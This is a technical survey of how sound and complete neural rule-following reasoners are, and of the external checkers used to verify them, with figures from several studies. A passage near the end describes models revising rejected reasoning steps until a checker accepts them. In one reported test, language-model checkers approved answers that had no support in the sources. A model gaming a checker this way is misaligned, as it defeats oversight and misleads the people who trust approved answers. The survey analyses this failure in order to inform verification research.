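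A network's design can make it impossible to apply a correct rule without also drawing false conclusions. Take the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent:

Parent(x, z) ∧ Parent(z, y) → Grandparent(x, y)

Morris and colleagues show that if a monotone network with maximum and a monotone scoring function always applies a rule of this form, it must also apply a looser rule in which nothing connects the two people. An example is

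Parent(x, z) ∧ Parent(w, y) → Grandparent(x, y)

Under this rule, anyone who has a child is a grandparent of anyone who has a parent. The network processes the surroundings of x and y separately, so it can't check that the same person z occurs in both. Such a network must therefore be unsound if it is maximal with respect to the grandparent rule.

The scoring function DistMult always gives R(x, y) and R(y, x) the same score, however the network is trained. A network that uses it and predicts that Ann is Bob's parent must therefore also predict that Bob is Ann's parent.

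Networks that average over neighbours are a third case. Non-negative weights do not make them monotone, because one more neighbour without a property lowers the average. In 2025, Morris and Horrocks proved that some of these networks have no equivalent set of rules, even in full first-order logic. Their example network predicts a property if and only if at least half of a thing's neighbours have it, and first-order logic can't express that comparison.

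They also proved that the only monotone rules such networks can always apply are very simple ones and rules that follow from those. For example, suppose a network always applies the rule "whoever owns at least three sheep is a shepherd". If an owner of three sheep gets more and more chickens, the rule still applies, but the average approaches what it would be for someone who owns only a chicken. In the limit, the network must predict "shepherd" for that person too, so it also applies the rule "whoever owns anything is a shepherd". The networks that Morris and Horrocks trained performed well on test data but learned some nonsensical rules of this simple kind.

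Attention in a transformer is also a weighted average. The theorem doesn't cover transformers, but the same dilution causes the length limit in Xue and colleagues' hand-built transformer. Adding applicable rules can remove a conclusion in that network, so the argument behind the finite check fails for it.

### What general verification tools prove

Without monotonicity, one can still try to prove that a property holds for every input in a chosen region. Reachability analysis does this by passing a whole set of inputs through the network at once. *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (September 2026) proves that, for a graph with fixed connections and a range of possible vertex labels, the computed set of outputs contains every output the network can produce. If that whole set lies above the prediction threshold, so does every actual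 output.

The proof goes layer by layer. Multiplying by weights and adding neighbours together causes no error, because the method can transform the set exactly. The error comes from the ReLU function, max(0, x), which bends at zero. If x lies between −1 and 1, a common approximation allows every y with

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y ≤ (x + 1)/2

At x = 0 this allows values up to 1/2, although the true value is 0. The computed set can therefore cross the threshold even if no actual output does.

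"Sound" and "complete" have yet another meaning for a verifier. It is sound if everything it certifies is true, and complete if it can certify everything that is true. Reachability with approximate ReLUs is sound but incomplete, because it sometimes ends without an answer. One can make it complete by splitting the inputs at each bend, where x = 0. Each piece then has an exact answer, but k undecided ReLUs can produce 2ᵏ pieces.

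Faster methods exist, but there is probably none that is fast in every case. For ReLU networks, finding an input that violates a property is NP-complete, which means that an efficient method would also solve every problem in a large class of hard search problems. A short construction shows why. Take a formula made of clauses such as "p or not q or r", and use the truth values as inputs between 0 and 1. A network can compute a penalty for this clause:

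max(0, 1 − p − (1 − q) − r)

If every input is exactly 0 or 1, the penalty is 0 when the clause is true and 1 when it is false. The network can also penalise inputs strictly between 0 and 1, since

x − max(0, 2x − 1)

is 0 only at the two ends. The sum of all the penalties can reach 0 only if some assignment makes every clause true. Proving that the output always stays above 0 therefore means proving that the formula has no solution, which is a standard hard problem.

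Transformers are no easier to verify in general, because their feedforward parts can contain networks like this one. Attention adds products and exponentials, which a verifier also has to bound. An idealised transformer with exact arithmetic and no limit on intermediate symbols can simulate any computer program. Questions about its complete runs then include the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve. Real transformers have limited precision and a maximum length, so checking every input would eventually give an answer, but there are far too many inputs for this to be practical.

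### One region or every rule set

Verification can still be useful even though it is hard in the worst case. A typical task is to prove that an image classifier gives the same answer when each pixel changes slightly. For such small changes, most ReLUs stay on one side of the bend, so only a few need to be split into two cases.

The problem is different for a reasoner that takes rules as input, because changing a rule switches inputs from 0 to 1, and a proof about all rule sets has to cover every combination of such switches. Many more ReLUs can then be either active or inactive. A proof about the neighbourhood of one rule set would establish little about another, because numbers halfway between two rules do not represent any rule.

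Rule-following makes part of the task easier. If a next-state predictor gets a single step right from every possible state, all its runs are correct, so long runs need no separate verification. To look for an unsound step, a verifier can search for a set of rules and a state for which the network outputs F even though F is not in the state and no rule with head F applies. Anyone can confirm such an error by running the network once and checking the rules, but proving that no such input exists takes more computation.

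For very small problems, testing every possible input can prove the properties. If the order of the rules makes no difference to the network, the 192 non-trivial rules over six statements form about 56 million sets of at most four rules. Pairing each set with each of the 64 possible states gives about 3.6 billion inputs, which a small network could process. But Xue and colleagues used 32 rules in their tests, and there are about 10³⁶ sets of exactly that size.

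Graph networks avoid this growth because they use the same weights for every named thing, so a proof about a and b also covers Ann and Dolly. A next-state predictor with a separate place for each statement has no such guarantee, so it may handle the recipe for wool correctly but fail on an identical recipe for string. To get a similar shortcut for transformers, researchers would have to build this symmetry into the design and find a substitute for monotonicity that still holds when the network uses attention.

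### Proving the rules instead of the network

Researchers can also extract readable rules from a network and study those. How useful this is depends on how closely the rules match the network. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) trains a small decision tree to reproduce a graph classifier's predictions and reads a rule off each path through the tree. It then measures how often the rules and the classifier agree. High agreement in these tests makes the rules a useful summary, but it doesn't prove that they always match the classifier.

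*Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) describes networks that can correspond exactly to formulas of Łukasiewicz logic, in which truth values lie between 0 and 1. If every neuron meets a certain condition, the network and the formula compute the same function, so a proof about one also applies to the other. Otherwise, the formula only approximates the network, but the method bounds the error.

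SATNet, an intermediate case, is a network layer that learns logical constraints from solved examples such as completed Sudoku grids. It is designed to satisfy as many of the learned constraints as possible, but it replaces the yes-or-no variables with continuous vectors so that training can adjust the weights. In *Learning Reliable Logical Rules with SATNet*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) looked for the rules in those weights.

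Rounding SATNet's trained weights, the obvious way to read off its rules, failed. SATNet is supposed to store each constraint as a row of the numbers 1, −1 and 0, but training produces numbers in between. Li and colleagues trained it on 4 × 4 Sudoku, where it solved 99.89% of the test puzzles, and then rounded the weights using every possible cut-off. None of the rounded versions solved a single test puzzle, even with an exact solver. When they put the true Sudoku rules directly into SATNet's weights, it solved only 54%. So the trained network solved puzzles well without storing the rules in the expected form.

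They had more success with a matrix derived from those weights, which contains one number for each pair of variables. They interpret each number as a reward or penalty for the two variables being equal. This is enough to express any propositional rule, if necessary with the help of extra variables. The crafting rule A → B, for instance, becomes three terms:

- add 1 if A and B are equal
- subtract 1 if A is true
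- add 1 if B is true

The total is −1 if A is true and B is false, and 1 in the other three cases. Maximising the total therefore favours the three cases that satisfy the rule over the one that breaks it. Li and colleagues translated the learned numbers into weighted logical constraints of this kind, which an exact solver can process.

The decoded constraints solved every Sudoku puzzle in the test set. Li and colleagues also proved that the constraints give the same answers as the human-written rules for every puzzle with a unique solution. To do this, they had to show that, whatever numbers the puzzle provides, the solution with the highest total also satisfies the written rules. They obtained similar proofs for learned versions of addition, counting and parity (whether a string contains an odd number of ones).

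These proofs apply to the decoded constraints together with an exact solver. SATNet itself still got some puzzles wrong because its approximate search did not always find the best solution to the constraints it had learned. Li and colleagues therefore use the exact solver instead when they need reliable answers.

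## Can an outside checker guarantee them?

An outside checker can guarantee soundness without any proof about the network's weights, provided the facts and rules are already in formal notation. It tests each conclusion the network proposes and discards those that no rule supports. It can also guarantee maximality, but only by deriving every conclusion that follows from the facts and rules, which is the network's whole task.

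### Rejecting what has no support

Suppose the accepted state is s and the network proposes n as the next one. The checker keeps a proposed statement only if it is already in s or is the head of a rule whose body lies inside s. It also puts back anything in s that the network dropped, which takes no reasoning. The new state is

s ∪ (n ∩ Apply(s))

Every run built this way is sound and monotone, whatever the network proposes.

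Say the player has a sheep and a log, and the network proposes {A, B, F, G}, where G is again a diamond. The checker keeps the wool, because A → B applies. It rejects the fishing rod, whose recipe doesn't apply yet, and the diamond, which has no recipe, and it restores the log. The result is {A, B, D}. The stick is missing, but the checker can't tell this from the proposal alone. It would have to go through the recipes and find that D → E applies. A checker that does this for every recipe has computed Apply(s), so it can output {A, B, D, E} without the network.

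Of the two degenerate models, the one that only repeats its input has its output passed through the filter unchanged, and it never derives anything. The one that asserts everything becomes a perfect reasoner once filtered, because removing all unsupported statements from the full vocabulary leaves exactly Apply(s). But the checker then has to test every statement in the vocabulary, so it is doing the forward chaining.

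The checker must compare proposals with the accepted state, not with the network's earlier output. If the network proposes a log for a player who has only a sheep, the checker rejects the log. It must also reject a stick made from that log, because the log never entered the accepted state.

Checking support also takes less computation than finding omissions. If the network outputs the rule behind a conclusion, the checker only has to look at that rule. For example, the grandparent rule has three variables, so it has a billion possible instances in a database of 1,000 people. Confirming that Ann is Cleo's grandparent through Bob takes two lookups, but checking that no grandparent is missing requires going through all the parent facts, even with an efficient engine.

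Completeness is a little easier to check than maximality, since only the last state matters. If that state contains the starting facts and the head of every rule whose body it contains, then it contains the whole closure. A checker can confirm this in one pass through the rules, however many steps the run took. For plain statements, though, an efficient program can compute the closure itself with about as much work.

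### What the network is still for

The crafting recipes don't require a network, because a short program is exact and faster. A network is more useful when the closure is too large to compute. Even the rule that every number has a successor gives an infinite closure, and a library of mathematics allows so many inferences that an unguided search may never reach the right one. The network can then suggest the next step while a program checks it, so a bad suggestion wastes time but never produces a false theorem.

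This works best when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a formula satisfied by exactly one assignment of truth values. Checking a proposed assignment takes one pass through the formula. But if a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, no fast randomised method can find the assignment for every such formula. *CPUNeSy* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) lists several theorem provers that combine a network with symbolic reasoning, including AlphaGeometry, which tackled olympiad geometry. AlphaGeometry's language model suggests new points to add to a diagram, and a deduction engine works out what follows.

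The network is also needed to translate text into symbols, because forward chaining works on symbols and most rules and facts that people care about are in prose. If a language model does the translation, the checker's guarantee holds only for the translated rules and facts. Suppose the text mentions only a sheep, but the model's translation includes a sheep and a log. The fishing rod then follows by four valid rule applications, and a checker that is given only the symbols will accept all four.

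### Controlling what the model writes down

CPUNeSy, a system from Li and Qiu's team, tries to control this translation. A language model proposes facts and Horn rules, and a gate checks each proposal against the source text before it enters the symbolic state. An ordinary program then derives the answer, and the gate checks every step before the system releases the answer. The model also reads each question twice, and the system abstains if the two readings lead to different answers.

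One of the gate's checks requires no understanding of the text. The model may propose facts only from a fixed vocabulary that contains no rule heads. In the crafting example, it could write that the player has a sheep or a log, but not that the player has string or a fishing rod. The model therefore can't state the answer as a premise, and any derivation of the fishing rod has to use a rule. The restriction makes it awkward to record that a player starts with string, because this would need a separate statement, "starts with string", and a rule that derives "has string" from it. The check also doesn't stop the model from inventing a log.

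Li and colleagues prove that every answer the system releases follows from the accepted facts and rules, by a derivation no deeper than a set limit. They also prove that withdrawing a source fact removes every stored conclusion whose derivation used it. (Monotonicity forbids such removals within a run, but here the premises themselves have changed.)

The theorem assumes that both parts of the gate are sound. Soundness is easy to achieve with Horn rules for the part that checks derivations. The part that checks sources must never accept a fact or rule that the text doesn't support, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established this for the natural-language checkers in their experiments. For questions about text, the theorem therefore guarantees only that an answer follows from the system's interpretation of the text.

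They tested the system on 240 legal questions that need two to four rule applications. Some lack a link in the middle of the chain, so the conclusion doesn't follow. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with abstentions counted as errors. Logic-LM is an earlier system that has a language model write a formal problem for a solver.

| Method | All questions | Questions with a missing link |
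|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 84.6 | 69.2 |
| Language model with retrieved text | 87.9 | 75.8 |
| Logic-LM | 83.3 | 68.3 |
| Solver without the gate | 98.8 | 99.2 |
| CPUNeSy | 97.1 | 98.3 |

Nearly all the improvement comes from having a program do the derivation. CPUNeSy scored slightly below the plain solver, though the difference could easily be due to chance. It answered 233 questions, all correctly, and abstained on seven. Based on the cost formula that Li and colleagues give, it gave two fewer wrong answers than the plain solver but abstained six more times and used about 145,000 more tokens. The extra controls are worthwhile only if a wrong answer is more than three times as bad as an abstention, before counting the extra tokens. These runs stated the vocabulary restriction only in the prompt, and Li and colleagues later tested an enforced version by replaying recorded outputs.

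Reading was harder on ContractNLI, a set of questions about whether a contract supports a given claim. With DeepSeek as the reader, the two readings agreed on a wrong answer 252 times. The system then checked the facts against the contract and withheld 63 of those answers, along with 51 correct ones. That left 189 wrong answers, about 11% of all the answers the system released. With another model, Seed, the same check withheld 14 correct answers and only 8 of the 128 wrong ones.

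The check on sources is itself a language model, so it can misread a clause in the same way as the first reader. Extra readings don't help when they all make the same mistake. Two of the five models tested on the legal questions, DeepSeek and Qwen2.5-72B, tended to repeat their errors from one reading to the next. With these models, CPUNeSy scored 7.9 points lower than the better of the two methods that used no solver.

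### Looking for contradictions

*RvLLM* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses forward chaining to look for contradictions between a model's output and expert-written rules. A language model reads the output and its context and marks each relevant statement as true, false or unknown. If forward chaining derives a statement marked false, there is a contradiction. If it derives one marked unknown, RvLLM queries the original model about it and reports a contradiction if the model answers that it is false. For example, if a model claims that 15.12 is greater than 15.2, it follows that 151.2 is greater than 152, which the model will probably say is false when queried.

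RvLLM can catch omissions that the filter misses, but it can also miss unsupported claims that the filter would reject. Suppose the player has only a sheep. If the model leaves out the string, RvLLM derives it by forward chaining and queries it. But if the model adds the claim that the player has a fishing rod, RvLLM finds no contradiction, because having both a sheep and a fishing rod breaks no recipe.

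In one experiment, models had to spot violations of Singapore's rail regulations in 304 short scenarios, 24 of which contained none. A research scientist spent three days turning 31 of the 53 regulations into rules. GPT-4.1 found 58% of the violations alone and 81% with RvLLM. Adding RvLLM could not lower the detection rate, because a violation counts as found if either the model or RvLLM finds it. For the same reason, it could not reduce false alarms, which increased for six of the 13 models. Gemini 2.0 Flash did worst, going from no false alarms to 17%, although that is only about four of the 24 scenarios without violations.

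In a test on school-level inequalities, the number of wrong solutions RvLLM caught depended heavily on which model read them. Qwen 2.5 7B got 23 of the 40 problems wrong. RvLLM found contradictions in 12 of these solutions when DeepSeek-V3 read them, but in only 5 when Qwen 2.5 32B did, with the same rules and forward chaining. The rules covered only three kinds of mistake, which accounted for 15 of the wrong solutions, so RvLLM could have found at most 15.

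### When soundness is a percentage

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a checker called Automated Reasoning checks, or ARc, which compares chatbot answers with a company's written policies. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) reports that ARc exceeds 99% soundness. By the definitions used so far, a reasoner is either sound or not, so this percentage needs explaining.

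ARc first has a language model translate the policy into formal rules, which experts can correct. When a chatbot answers a question, three language models each translate the exchange into premises and a conclusion. ARc approves the answer only if the translations agree and a solver proves that the conclusion follows from the rules and premises. It first checks that the premises don't contradict the rules, because a contradiction would entail any answer.

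In one example, a senior citizen with $35.40 asks whether that is enough to visit a park in the low season, and the chatbot says no. The park's policy has a discount, a processing fee, a tax, and credits that cost less than they are worth. The solver found a way to use the credits that brings the total to $35.34, so the chatbot's answer, which two Claude models had accepted, doesn't follow from the policy.

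A later version of the paper, by An, Bayless and colleagues, defines the percentage as

soundness = 1 − (wrong approvals / all decisions)

They tested ARc three times on each of 563 question-and-answer pairs about policy documents, using rules that nobody had corrected by hand. This gave 1,689 decisions:

| | Valid answers | Answers that are not valid |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 169 | 10 |
| Not approved | 962 | 548 |

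Ten wrong approvals in 1,689 decisions give a soundness of 99.4%. But ARc approved only 179 answers, so 5.6% of its approvals were wrong. It also approved only 15% of the valid answers. A checker can score high on soundness by rarely approving anything. One that approved 3% of answers at random would score 99% on this test.

An and colleagues acknowledge that the measure rewards abstention, and they report the other figures beside it. They chose it because a company with thousands of conversations a day wants to know how likely any given request is to end in a wrong approval. A customer who has just received an approved answer would care more about the one-in-18 figure.

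The marketing is easier to misread. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". In the paper's test, ARc detected 15% of the correct responses, and its accuracy in the ordinary sense was 42%. The announcement is older than the paper and may rest on a different test.

Using three translations instead of one cut wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but it also cut correct ones from 317 to 169. Correcting the formal rules by hand looks more promising, because it improved both figures in a small study of an airline's refund policy. The policy first denies refunds to anyone who did not travel on a flight that operated, and later lists exceptions, such as for passengers who were denied boarding. The automatic translation had missed the link between this rule and its exceptions. After several person-hours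 of corrections, wrong approvals fell from two to none in 62 test cases, and the share of valid answers that ARc approved rose from 25% to 45.5%. With so few cases, however, the true rate of wrong approvals could still be nearly 5%, and only about a third of the cases were held out while the rules were being corrected. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) also acknowledges that the quality of the results depends on how well the policy is defined.

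### Making translation errors harmless

When a translator writes a rule for a reasoner to rely on, leaving out a condition does more damage than adding a needless one. If the translator drops the stick from C ∧ E → F and writes C → F, the reasoner will infer fishing rods that the text doesn't support. With a needless condition, it only misses some conclusions. Such a rule should therefore claim no more than the text does. A requirement that a system enforces should err on the side of strictness, since that blocks some acceptable cases but lets no violation through.

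*Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) builds a method on this idea. One example is the requirement that all requests to a payment service be authenticated. A language model writes several formal versions, such as "every request carries valid credentials" and the stricter "every request uses mutual TLS", a protocol in which both sides prove their identity. A solver sorts the versions by logical strength. The search starts with strict versions that guarantee the requirement and moves to weaker ones as long as the guarantee holds. At each move, a language model judges only the extra cases the weaker version would allow.

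Acar and Goldweber prove that if this judge never accepts an entailment that fails, the chosen version is safe to enforce, no matter how poor the candidates are. If the judge misses some entailments, the chosen version is only stricter than it needs to be. On 20 expert-reviewed security requirements, the method always chose a safe version, while a majority vote among the candidates chose an unsafe one in 25% of cases. Asking the same judge about each whole formula also led to an unsafe choice in 25% of cases, so asking smaller questions seems to help.

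But the theorem again depends on an unproved assumption about a language model. Acar and Goldweber confirmed three unsafe choices among 152 further requirements. They examined only the cases that another language model had flagged, so there may be more.

### Checkers that learn

The same translation problem arises when the checker examines a model's own reasoning. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) translates each step of a chain of thought into first-order logic before checking it. A learned checker avoids the translation by reading each step as written and predicting whether it is valid. Balcan and colleagues ask what data such a checker would need.

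They judge a checker against a trusted reasoner, which supplies a set of correct solutions to each problem. For a given problem, a checker is

- stepwise sound if every partial solution it accepts is the beginning of a correct solution in the set
- overall sound if every full solution it accepts is in the set
- γ-complete if it accepts at least a share γ of the correct solutions, weighted by how often the trusted reasoner produces them.

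Stepwise soundness is stricter here than in Xue and colleagues' definition. If the question is whether the player can make string, and the trusted solution derives wool and then string, a stepwise sound checker must reject a solution that starts with the stick, even though the recipe for the stick applies. Completeness also has a different meaning here. It concerns which correct solutions the checker accepts, so a complete checker does not prevent a reasoner from leaving out conclusions.

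Balcan and colleagues assume that the learner chooses from N candidate checkers, one of which is right. The data it needs depend on the goal:

| Goal | Training data | Number of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Few errors on solutions like those in training | Correct and faulty solutions, with the first faulty step marked | Grows with log N |
| On most problems, accept every correct solution and no faulty one | Problems with all their correct solutions, which must be few | Grows with log N |
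| On most problems, accept most correct solutions and no faulty one | Problems with one random correct solution each | Grows with N |

For the second goal, the learner makes its own faulty examples by replacing a step of a correct solution with every other possible step, which requires a finite list of possible steps. For the third, it has no faulty examples, so it accepts a solution only if every candidate that fits the training data would accept it. With a million candidates, an error rate of 1% and 95% confidence, about 1,700 examples are enough for either of the first two goals. For the third, with 90% of correct solutions accepted, the bound is roughly 700 million examples.

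The first goal is the easiest to meet in practice, but it gives little protection once a model can respond to the checker. If the checker rejects a model's fourth step, the model will change that step and try again. Its new attempts may look unlike anything in the training data, and only one of them has to get through. Even if the checker has only a 1% chance of accepting each faulty attempt, the chance that it accepts at least one of 100 independent attempts is about 63%.

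An and colleagues found this problem in language models that act as checkers. They let a model revise its answers up to ten times, using each checker's feedback. The source documents contained no answer to 14 of the questions. Three of the language-model checkers eventually approved an answer to all 14, while a panel of three language-model judges approved nine and ARc approved one.

Repeated attempts can't get a faulty derivation past a program that checks Horn derivations, because the program judges every derivation correctly. On most problems, this also holds for a learned checker that meets the second goal, but only if new problems come from the same source as the training problems. On the remaining problems, it may accept faulty solutions. The method for the third goal never accepts a faulty solution to any problem, because the right checker is always among the candidates that have to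 agree. On unfamiliar problems, however, it may reject most of the correct solutions. Ordinary training produces a single network and doesn't require many candidates to agree. Anyone who trains a network to do the checking therefore has to ask, as with the reasoner, whether it is still right on problems unlike those it learned from. Balcan and colleagues say that their guarantee falls short of exact learning, the standard György and colleagues proposed for reasoners, which requires being correct on every input.
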